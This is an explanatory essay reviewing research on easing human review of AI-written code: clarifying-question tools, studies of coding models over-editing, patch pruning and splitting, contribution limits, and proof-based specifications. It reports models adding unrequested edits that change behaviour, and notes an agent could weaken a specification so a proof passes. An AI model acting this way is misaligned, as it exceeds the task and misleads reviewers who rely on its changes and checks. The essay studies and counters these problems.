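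The software developer Armin Ronacher (2025) skips plan mode and has the agent write clarifying questions instead. He answers them in a text editor, then he and the agent revise a shared file until it is good enough to hand over. Plan modes now include similar questions; Anthropic's documentation describes multiple-choice ones, which are especially common before Claude proposes a plan. A planning agent that asks many such questions is close to Aporia, but it would still lack a separate, lasting list of the answers with tests attached to each one. Participants rated that list the most useful part of Aporia.

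### Decisions made while the code takes shape

Some tools bring up a decision only after a model has generated code, when there is something concrete to ask about. Pail, which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built after their trial with students, brings up decisions both before and after the code is generated. Next to the code and the chat, it displays open design questions, the requirements a person has confirmed, the decisions the model made without asking, and definitions of the project's terms. Most items come with alternatives, and a button lets the person try one immediately.

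All 11 people who tested Pail found at least one alternative they had not considered that influenced their design. Ten found the lists useful. But nearly everyone complained of too much information, because one click could change the code, the chat and the lists all at once. One participant asked, "Ah! What part of this is important?" Participants made little use of Pail's reasons for its suggestions, since trying an alternative was easier than working out whether the reason was valid. The researchers had encouraged participants to use Pail's features, so the study doesn't show how many people would use them without encouragement.

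*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) suggests the next few lines of a program and highlights a handful of places where a different choice would change how the program behaves. In one example, a website stores passwords, and the model suggests SHA-256, a fast way of scrambling them. The programmer can click on the highlighted name to see other methods, each with a short explanation. One of these is scrypt, which needs a lot of memory and so makes it harder for an attacker to guess passwords in bulk.

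HiLDe chooses what to highlight by combining the language model's uncertainty with a second model's rating of how much each alternative would matter. The uncertainty comes from the probabilities that the language model assigns to many possible continuations at every step. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide because it is often high for trivial choices, such as variable names, and low for popular functions that happen to be insecure.

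In a test with 18 programmers, most of them students, code written with HiLDe contained 31% fewer vulnerabilities than code written with an ordinary completion tool based on the same model. Participants took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 with the ordinary tool. Whole tasks took about 30% longer, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not report a higher workload. HiLDe made the code safer by getting people to evaluate more of it, which is worth the extra time for password storage but not for a page layout.

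TiCoder lets a person settle a decision without reading any code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had a model write many versions of a function and many possible tests, then ran every test on every version. TiCoder shows the person a test that some versions pass and others fail, and asks whether the test is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the shared elements of two lists without saying whether an element that occurs twice should appear twice in the result. If the person rejects a test that expects the duplicate, TiCoder discards every version that would keep it.

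TiCoder picks the test that divides the versions most evenly. Its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

With ten versions, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, and either answer from the person eliminates five versions. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 1/9, and the person's answer will probably eliminate only one.

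Fifteen programmers, nine of them from universities, had to find the correct function among five AI-written candidates or recognise that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time with no help and 84% of the time when they first confirmed or rejected two tests. They also reported much less mental effort with the tests, and the time they took did not change significantly.

In another version of TiCoder, participants had to supply the expected result themselves, and their success rate was 64%, which was not reliably better than with no help. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. This suggests that people find a correct example easier to recognise than to produce. They might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed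 it. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct version of the code, and the person can only choose among wrong ones or reject them all.

Socrates, a tool presented in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach furthest. It starts with a collection of candidate programs that all fit the examples a person has given. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and in her one example she is the only person smiling. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling fits that example just as well. Socrates describes an imaginary photo for which the programs would produce different results, groups the programs by result, and offers up to four answers, such as "only Alice" or "Alice and Person X". A language model puts the question into plain English, but Socrates chooses the question through logical analysis of the programs.

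The aim is to eliminate many candidates whatever the person answers. If H is the number of candidates and H₁ to Hₖ are the numbers that match each of the k answers, the share that any answer is guaranteed to eliminate is

1 − max(H₁, …, Hₖ) / H

If a question divides 100 programs into groups of 30, 30, 20 and 20, every answer eliminates at least 70 of them. Socrates balances this minimum share against the question's complexity, because even a question that separates the programs perfectly is useless if nobody understands it.

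With simulated users who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, while earlier tools that ask people to supply the correct output found it in roughly 76% to 86%. Barnaby and colleagues then tried the questions on 18 computer science students, who answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to provide outputs. However, a task typically takes four or more questions. If mistakes are independent, someone with 88.5% accuracy will get four in a row right about 61% of the time, compared with 17% for someone with 64.1% accuracy. Because one wrong answer can eliminate the right program, a tool like this needs to let users go back and change their answers.

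Socrates also works only in small, specialised programming languages, for jobs such as rearranging tables and editing photos, where software can analyse exactly what a program will do. Nobody can yet do this for a large web application. Aporia covers whole codebases by using a language model to choose the questions, with no guarantee that they are the ones that matter.

| Tool | What the person reads or answers | What exists at that point |
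|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | A plan, sometimes after a few questions | No new code |
| Kiro | Requirements, design and task list | No new code |
| Aporia | Yes/no questions and a list of past answers | No new code |
| Pail | Questions, requirements and unstated decisions, with alternatives | Often a working prototype |
| HiLDe | Highlighted choices within suggested lines | The suggested lines |
| TiCoder | Tests to confirm or reject | Candidate versions the person hasn't read |
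| Socrates | Multiple-choice questions about behaviour | Candidate programs the person hasn't read |

### How the method fails

Clicking yes every time is the fastest way to finish a list of yes/no questions, and one participant in the Aporia study admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some. The same participant added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded the authors, although the site stores no information about either. This habit would probably appear in a log of answers as a long run of quick approvals with no comments or later edits. Concrete examples may discourage it. In one TiCoder task, both proposed tests were wrong, and every participant who had to confirm or reject them rejected both.

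A more serious failure is that the important question never comes up. One HiLDe task was to open a file only if it was inside a safe folder. The folder could contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to somewhere else on the computer, so the program could end up opening a file outside the folder. Many participants chose an alternative in HiLDe that fixed a related weakness, but none of them fixed this one with HiLDe. One person fixed it with the ordinary tool after reading outside documentation. TiCoder and Socrates can also miss the important question, because they generate questions from disagreements between candidates. If every candidate lets contractors see invoices, neither tool will generate a question about whether contractors should have that access.

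A person can't find a missing question by rereading the list of decisions. People usually discover it when they notice the program doing something nobody chose. Even with Aporia, participants' descriptions left out an average of 1.71 rules that were in their code. With Claude Code the average was 2.57, but the difference could be due to chance. Kasibatla and colleagues let people add their own decisions to reduce the risk, but they say that how to find the decisions an agent has failed to raise is still an open problem. A separate agent could list the behaviours in the finished code that don't correspond to any recorded decision, which would at least show the reviewer where the record is incomplete.

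Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always look at the tests that either tool produced. One called Aporia's tests "very useful" and then said, "But I didn't really use them". Some used the names of the test suites to decide what to try out on the site. If the agent misunderstands a decision, it can write both the test and the code to match the misunderstanding. The test then passes, and the mistake first shows when the site behaves differently from the Decision Bank. Aporia also sometimes found faults in its own tests but did not fix them, to avoid overriding the person's decisions. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that it should turn such faults into new questions.

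Deciding everything in advance can also commit people too early. Three participants had trouble changing direction partway through a task with Aporia, and two preferred the smoother flow of a conventional agent. Some things are hard to know before the program runs. Pail's users often discovered from the first working prototype that they and the agent had imagined different things. For instance, two of them had agreed on a map and got a diagram of rectangles and triangles. The post by ezyang argues more generally that people learn things by writing and running code that they could not easily have worked out by thinking. If a team keeps editing its decisions soon after the first run, it probably made them too early.

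Finally, decision fatigue can make people's answers less reliable as the questions add up. Stack Overflow cites figures from Smartsheet, a maker of work-management software, showing that its business customers' activity rose 46% in a year. Smartsheet's product and technology chief, Pratima Arora, says that working hours have stayed the same while the number of decisions has grown. This evidence comes from company figures and interviews, and the article includes no measurement of whether decisions got worse. The studies of Aporia, HiLDe and TiCoder don't show whether this happens either, because their sessions lasted at most about 90 minutes. One participant welcomed Aporia's continued questions, saying they would otherwise have stopped after five or six decisions, but might not have welcomed them at the end of a long day.

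If people get careless towards the end of a list, the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm should come first. TiCoder and Socrates instead rank questions by how many candidates an answer would eliminate. A question about sort order might split the candidates in half, while a question about whether contractors can read invoices might separate only one candidate in twenty from the rest. Both tools would rank the question about sort order higher. A tool for real projects would also need to consider the harm of a wrong choice.

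### When asking costs more than it saves

A question is worth a person's time if the expected cost of letting the agent guess is higher than the cost of answering:

chance that the guess is wrong × cost of fixing it later > cost of answering

Participants in the Socrates study took about 48 seconds per question. Suppose an answer takes a minute and the agent would guess wrong 5% of the time. Asking saves time on average if fixing a wrong guess would take more than 20 minutes. A wrong button colour takes seconds to fix, so the agent should pick one without asking. It should ask about an access rule, because a wrong one might expose customers' invoices for months before anyone notices. As models get better at guessing, fewer questions will be worth asking, but even a perfect model can't work out whether contractors count as support staff if the people who know haven't written it down.

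The effort needed to fix a mistake depends partly on how easily people can see it. When a choice is visible on screen, trying it out is often quicker than discussing it, as Pail's users found. Questions are most useful for behaviour that people can't easily observe, such as permissions and what happens to data when something fails.

Many participants in the Aporia study similarly said they would use a tool like it for critical tasks or when they were unsure what they wanted, and a conventional agent for small edits with a clear goal. Kasibatla and colleagues chose open-ended tasks that involve many decisions, and they do not claim that their method suits bug fixes or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They also expect it to work less well for programs such as compilers, whose parts depend on each other so closely that single decisions are hard to separate and test.

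The documentation for the coding tool Kiro similarly advises against writing feature specifications for exploratory coding without clear goals. Kiro has a separate specification format for bug fixes, which the documentation recommends when breaking something that already works would cause serious problems. For most other fixes, the person already knows what the program should do, and the agent mainly needs to avoid changing anything else.

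## Keeping each change small and free of unneeded edits

A coding model can fix a bug and still change far more code than the fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) call this over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much*. In one of their examples, a Python function has an off-by-one boundary error that a programmer can fix by changing a single line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60. The new code validates the inputs, converts data types, handles missing values and resamples a curve.

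Both repairs pass the function's five tests, so a reviewer who looks only at test results can't tell them apart. But a reviewer who reads the longer one has to check several kinds of behaviour that nobody asked for. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer releases did not always add fewer lines than older ones.

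### Measuring excess edits

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know the smallest correct repair, but they rarely know it for real bugs. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted bugs in 400 working Python functions, averaging about ten lines each, by making one or two small changes to each function, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The minimal repair reverses those changes. In half of the functions, it affects a single token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

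They then calculated how much further each model's repair departed from the buggy code than the minimal repair did:

excess edit distance = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(minimal repair, buggy code)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 31 tokens has a distance of 0.31, so its excess is 0.30. A model that makes only the minimal repair has an excess of 0.

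The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of correct repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 95% of cases. A high excess score doesn't always mean a repair contains unnecessary edits. One annotator examined 100 high-scoring repairs and found unnecessary edits in 79, but judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on 4.

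Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify 530 correct repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% rewrote how the function processes its data. The 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects are the most worrying for a reviewer. In one case, a program saved each processor measurement on its own line, and GPT-5.5's repair saved them all as a single list. Any other program that reads the file line by line could now fail, even though the repair passed every test.

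### Testing whether each edit is needed

The extra lines in a large change may be useful, so size alone doesn't show that the change is over-edited. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether edits were needed by removing them piece by piece. They studied 7,660 successful runs of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, with 18 different models. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and 932 were on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

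They divided each patch (the agent's finished set of changes) into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They restored one block to its original state and reran the tests that define the task. If the tests now failed, the block was needed. Then they put the block back and tried the next one. The result for the whole patch is its necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

If a patch has nine blocks of code and eight are needed, its necessity precision is 8/9, or 0.89.

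On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally solved the same tasks. Of the extra edits, 61% were to test files, 13% were to documentation, and 21% were to code. Outside test files, the median model changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

Reviewers may find many of these tests useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code and ran different sets of tests against them. The tests that agents had added or edited caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. About 5% of the bugs were caught by the agents' tests but missed by the benchmark's. However, the usual way to show that a test detects the original problem is to run it and see it fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and agents did this for only 9% of the patches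 with test edits. These results also don't settle whether such tests can replace reading the code.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. This understates the problem because more than half of the patches had only one block, and a single-block patch is automatically counted as having no unneeded blocks. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% were unneeded.

Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that ran the code with and without each unneeded block and compared the results. In 89% of cases, the block changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Reviewers therefore can't safely skip these blocks.

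The agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks as part of the fix itself. Only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, so cleaning up after debugging, before submitting, would remove few of them.

The results are less reassuring on DeepSWE, where the tasks involve adding new features and patches have about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. About 20% of the code blocks in the average patch were unneeded, although some of those probably did something useful that the tests missed. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. SWE-bench Verified showed no such relationship.

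### Do agents over-edit more than developers?

Developers also write code that the tests don't require. Goel and colleagues graded the developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified in the same way and found an average necessity precision of 0.864, slightly below the agents' 0.887. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about equal.

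Under a stricter check, the agents' lead of 2.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified becomes a deficit of 4.5. Tests miss some behaviour that a good fix should have, so Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. This raised the developers' score to 0.970 and the agents' to 0.925.

The stricter check corrects a weakness in the tests, but it also favours developers. A developer's block that changes behaviour always counts as needed because it matches the developer's own patch, while an agent's block has to match a patch that the agent never saw. When Goel and colleagues instead counted every change in behaviour as needed, the agents were ahead again by 0.8 points. The data therefore can't show whether agents or developers over-edit more. Human reviewers could help by judging which blocks they would remove,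 but Goel and colleagues have left that for later work.

Differences between models are much clearer. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task, while Claude left 0.34. A team could reduce over-editing just by choosing a different model.

### Reconciling the two studies

Zhu and colleagues found widespread over-editing, while Goel and colleagues found that agents mostly write code that the task needs. The findings differ partly because the tasks differ. When a ten-line function has one wrong token, almost any additional change is excessive. A task in a full project usually requires more code, so a smaller share of the patch is likely to be unnecessary.

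One measure can also be too lenient and the other too strict. Goel and colleagues treat adjacent changed lines as one block and count the block as needed if removing it breaks the tests. If an agent rewrites a whole function and the rewrite contains the fix, all of it counts as needed. GPT-5.4's patch would get a perfect score if its 60 added lines formed one block with the correction. Excess edit distance would detect the rewrite, but it also penalises a valid fix that is longer than the minimal one.

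The studies also differ in which models they tested and how. Zhu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had to answer a single prompt. Goel and colleagues tested mostly newer models, which worked as agents that could explore the project and run tests.

Older systems may have added more unneeded code. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 program-repair systems that were on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025. The median system's successful patches were 2.22 times the size of the developers', close to the 2.33 times that Goel and colleagues found. But tests can't explain most of that excess, because the median system edited tests or bug-reproduction scripts in only seven of its solved tasks. Its patches also increased the number of possible paths through the code by 44% more than the developers' patches did.

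But Luo and colleagues averaged the percentage differences across tasks, which gives a lot of weight to tiny fixes. If a developer changed one line and a system changed four, that counts as 300% more. This weighting makes it hard to say how much agents have improved since then.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that GitHub pull requests by agents and people differed relatively little in the number of lines added or changed, and more clearly in how many files they touched and how they were divided into commits. Size therefore doesn't seem to be the main difference, and a tool that warned reviewers about every long patch would raise many false alarms. It would do better to count tests and code separately and to look for rewrites inside large blocks.

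### Asking or training models to change less

The easiest way to reduce unneeded edits is to ask the model to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to their request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of models and reasoning settings, average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

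The clause helped most with the models that over-edited most. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, which was still more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the clause.

Stricter instructions can reduce edits further. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the success rate about the same. Such a limit only makes sense if someone already knows the bug is tiny. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave the highest success rate, with an excess of 0.050.

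Luo and colleagues found no such benefit. Systems whose prompts asked for minimal patches produced patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. But the two groups of systems may have differed in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with and without the instruction, so their result is better evidence that it works, at least for short functions. Nobody has shown that the instruction works as well on large projects, but adding it takes almost no effort.

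Training could make the habit of making small edits more durable. Zhu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce the minimal repair for each of a set of programs with planted bugs. The trained model fixed 93% of new programs with the same kinds of bugs, but only 46% of programs with other kinds. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

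Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, worked much better. Every repair earned a reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

A correct repair earns 0.05 if its excess is 0.05, but −0.25 if its excess is 0.35, which is less than a failed repair earns. After this training, the model fixed 78% of programs with unfamiliar kinds of bugs, with an average excess of 0.05, and its general coding score stayed about the same.

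Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of supervised fine-tuning to overfitting. The model was trained on one correct answer for each bug and seems to have learned to reverse those particular bugs. Reinforcement learning rewards any small repair that works, so it can teach a general tendency to change little. The model learned nearly as well when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the model was acquiring a tendency more than a new skill.

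The preference carried over to real bugs in Java, a language not used in the training. The average number of changed tokens fell from 51.9 to 35.3, while the share of bugs fixed was almost unchanged. But that share was only about 7%, so the result is weak evidence of how a strong coding agent would respond to the same training. Most teams also can't retrain the models they use and would have to wait for developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do it.

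### Removing unneeded edits afterwards

A tool can also clean up a patch after the agent has finished. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In a self-audit, a model has to justify every block of the finished patch, and the tool deletes any block the model can't justify. In automatic pruning, the tool reverts the blocks one at a time and leaves out any block whose removal doesn't make a test fail. Pruning can't use the benchmark's tests, because a real project wouldn't have them, so it relies on the tests the agent ran, either alone or together with the project's existing tests.

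In the table, recall is the share of unneeded blocks that a method removed. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded according to the stricter check.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Patches broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 1.8% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 67% | 40% | 13.4% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67% | 46% | 10.9% |
| Removing only what self-audit and pruning with both sets of tests agree on | 27% | 68% | 1.7% |

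Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removes was needed. It could be used on only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, mostly because the rest had no suitable tests to run. Pruning broke 10.9% of these eligible patches, but that figure understates the risk for patches with more than one block of code. The tool never removes a patch's last block, so it could not have broken the 1,468 eligible patches that had only one. All of the broken patches must be among the other 1,027, so roughly a quarter of those stopped working.

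Pruning mostly goes wrong when it removes a block that does something useful that none of the available tests check. No test would fail, so in a real project the team might discover the missing behaviour only when a customer complained. It therefore seems safer to show the reviewer any block that can be removed without failing a test than to delete it automatically. Such a block is either unneeded or untested, and a reviewer would want to know in either case.

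Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass doesn't help much, because most of the unneeded code is already in the patch by then.

Luo and colleagues had more success with a separate, fairly small model that rewrites finished patches. They trained it on pairs of long and short patches for the same problem, then applied it to the output of four repair systems. The average patch went from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, and in almost every setting the systems solved at least as many tasks as before. When they instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general model, to shorten the patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

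A tool for shortening patches can also solve additional tasks, because the model can correct a faulty patch while rewriting it. The result is a new patch, so a team has to test it again, and any explanation the agent wrote for the original may no longer apply.

### Splitting large changes

Some changes are large because they do several things at once. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejecting them. It advises developers to give an agent one small, self-contained task at a time, or to ask for a series of smaller pull requests.

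The advice is older than coding agents, but there is surprisingly little evidence that splitting changes helps reviewers. For *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. The changes added a feature and reorganised existing code. Half of the participants received them in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. The researchers had planted three bugs, called seeded defects, to measure whether reviewers would find them.

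Splitting the change into two pull requests did not help participants find the bugs. Those with one pull request found 20 in total and those with two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Review time and understanding of the change's purpose did not differ significantly either. The one clear benefit was fewer false alarms. Participants reported six nonexistent problems with the combined pull request and one with the separate ones.

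That difference was statistically significant, but it was five comments, and di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They also cite an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks when changes were separated and took about as long. Splitting might help more when a change has thousands of lines, but neither experiment can show that.

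Newer research has improved how tools split changes. A series of small changes is most useful if the program still runs after each one, and many automatic methods don't ensure this. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that switches its default storage from "local" to "sqlite". One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list of available storage types, and another changes the default. If a tool puts these edits into separate steps, the program can't load after the first one because its default isn't on the list.

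The tool RucTangle has an agent group a patch's edits by purpose and order the groups. It then applies them one by one and checks after each step that the project's tests can still load. When a check fails, it changes the order, has the agent regroup the edits or, as a last resort, merges neighbouring steps. On 131 patches written by an agent, every series RucTangle produced passed the check at every step. With four other methods, between 21% and 37% of the series had at least one step that didn't run.

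Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the smaller steps helped coding agents repair faulty patches. They gave two agents the series together with the step that had probably introduced the fault. One agent's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. But in one attempt, a misleading description of a step made an agent repeatedly reconsider a correct repair. Such descriptions might also mislead human reviewers, but the study included none, so the older experiment by di Biase and colleagues remains more relevant to review burden.

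Splitting also creates work. Developers often submit a large task as a chain of small changes that build on each other. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) points out that developers have to merge these in order, and that revising an early change can affect every later one. Existing tools mostly treat each change separately, regardless of its position in the chain. If each approval takes a day and the reviewer starts on the next change only after approving the last, a chain of five takes a working week. A tool that splits changes should therefore let reviewers see the whole chain and start on later changes before approving earlier ones.

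### Limits on size and intake

A team can also refuse changes above a certain size. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that makes small improvements to existing code. The agent keeps a list of possible tasks, ranks them by how useful they are and how easy the result will be to review, and submits a pull request for the top task. Its instructions set a target of about 10 changed lines.

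The agent often missed the target. Over three months its median pull request had 37 changed lines, and the largest had 168. The team then raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. An instruction alone may make changes smaller on average, but a team that needs a firm limit has to enforce it in software.

Reviewers merged 32 of the 39 pull requests and rejected seven, four of which were duplicates. Half of the 39 were closed within about two and a quarter hours. These encouraging results probably came less from small size than from the choice of simple, repetitive tasks. Twenty-six of the pull requests dealt with violations of an automatic code checker's rules, and such changes are usually easy to review at any length. More than half of the nine pull requests over 100 lines were merged on the same working day. Williams and colleagues call for a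 better measure of review effort than size.

A limit on total lines could also discourage agents from writing tests, which account for most of their extra edits on SWE-bench Verified. Separate limits for code and tests would make more sense. No size limit would flag a short but risky edit like the two-line access check.

The Bloomberg team also controlled the number of changes by having a team member start the agent by hand each time, aiming for one pull request a day. An open-source project, where anyone can submit changes, can do the equivalent by restricting who may contribute. Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that a project has to limit incoming changes when they arrive faster than people can review them. The OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. In a backlog like that, many changes become too outdated to merge before anyone reads them.

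*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviews 50 documents about how projects and companies are responding to coding agents. Projects most often reported restricting contributions. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from people who can't change the code directly. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent accepts no outside code.

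Ghostty's policy attributes the problem to the loss of "natural effort-based backpressure". Writing a change used to take enough work to discourage people who weren't serious, and a limit on intake replaces some of that discouragement. In queueing terms, a project close to its reviewing capacity can greatly shorten its delays by turning away a small share of changes. But none of the documents Treude and Baltes reviewed measured whether restrictions improve the reviews that still take place.

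The restrictions also affect newcomers most. Maintainers have traditionally decided whom to trust by watching what people contribute, and contributors learn how a project works partly through review. If a project accepts changes only from people it already trusts, others have fewer chances to earn that trust, and the project may later run short of people who know the code well enough to review it. A cap on open pull requests per person partly avoids this problem, because a newcomer can still submit one good change.

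## Using tests and proofs in place of reading the implementation

Keeping a change small gives reviewers less code to read, but they still have to read all of it. They could skip the code if a trusted program confirmed that it meets a specification, a statement of what the code must do that is precise enough to check the code against. They would then review only the specification and the assumptions behind the check.

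Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that having an AI prove its code correct would be better than having humans review it. He would choose AI-written code with such a proof over handwritten code with its usual bugs. It does little harm if the AI writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent has to try again.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

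The kinds of evidence differ in how many inputs they cover and how much of the code's behaviour.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Values of the wrong kind, such as text in place of a number | Any wrong value of the right kind |
| Example test | Wrong results on a few chosen inputs | Results on all other inputs |
| Property test | Violations of a general rule on the random inputs tried | Rare inputs, and anything the rule omits |
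| Contract | Violations of a rule that pass unnoticed while the program runs | Anything the rule omits |
| Machine-checked proof | Violations of a rule on any input that meets stated conditions | Anything the rule omits, and false assumptions |

For a property test, a tool generates random inputs and checks that the rule holds for each one. If a fault affects a share p of the inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

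(1 − p)ⁿ

A thousand tests on randomly chosen inputs will miss a fault that affects one input in a thousand about 37% of the time. If the fault affects one input in a million, they will miss it 99.9% of the time.

A contract states what must be true before and after a function runs. The program checks the contract every time the function runs, so it can stop instead of returning a wrong result, but a customer may already be using the program by then. Language models can write useful contracts from plain descriptions of what code should do. On a benchmark of hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, such contracts caught one bug in eight, according to *Intent Formalization*.

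A machine-checked proof also covers inputs nobody thought to try. But if someone forgets to specify a rule, a proof is no more help than a test in catching code that breaks it.

### A specification for sorting a list

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the output is in order:

for every pair of neighbours: output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

This function satisfies it:

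```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so none can be out of order. An agent could therefore validly prove that this function meets the specification for every possible input.

The specification needs a second condition that connects the output to the input. It isn't enough to require that every number in the output comes from the input, because the empty list passes that too. Requiring the same length as well rules out the empty list, but still allows a function that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 1]. The missing condition is that every number occurs equally often in both lists:

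for every number v: count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Now the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3]. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can read these two conditions and ignore how the function works, even if it is a thousand lines long.

The specification still doesn't limit how long sorting takes. If the function sorts invoices by date, the specification also allows two invoices from the same day to come out in either order. Many proofs also cover only runs that finish, so a function that runs forever would pass. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats termination as something to prove separately.

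Experts also miss gaps in specifications. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements.

An automatic check can find gaps in a specification by altering a known correct answer and testing whether the specification rejects the altered version. If a specification for sorting accepts both [1, 3, 3] and [] as outputs for the same input, a condition is missing. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) applied a similar idea to 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Some programs passed verification against conditions that were too weak, and ordinary tests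 exposed the problem. The tool can also try to verify statements that should be false. If one passes, the tool sends the error back to the language model, which tries again.

### Reviewing 25 lines instead of 5,000

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, November 2026) proposes building the whole development process around specifications. An agent writes the code, a specification and a proof that the code meets it. A small proof checker confirms the proof, and the engineer reads only the specification. Hickey contrasts a 25-line specification with 5,000 lines of generated code and estimates that the method would reduce the attention people spend on review by more than 90%.

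An agent could weaken the specification to make the proof easier, so every change has to pass four automatic gates before a person opens it:

1. The review tool hides everything except changes to the specification and the definitions it relies on.
2. A checker confirms that the proof has no loopholes, such as claims the agent simply declared true.
3. The system proves that at least one input satisfies the specification's conditions, then plants bugs in the code and confirms that each one breaks the proof.
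4. A separate agent derives example inputs and outputs from the original request and proves that they follow from the specification. The system also measures speed and memory use.

Hickey illustrates this with a program that forwards messages. The engineer reads 15 changed lines of specification, while 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof stay hidden. One rule is that the sender of any forwarded message must have permission for its topic. Two others cover the message format and limits on sending, memory and time.

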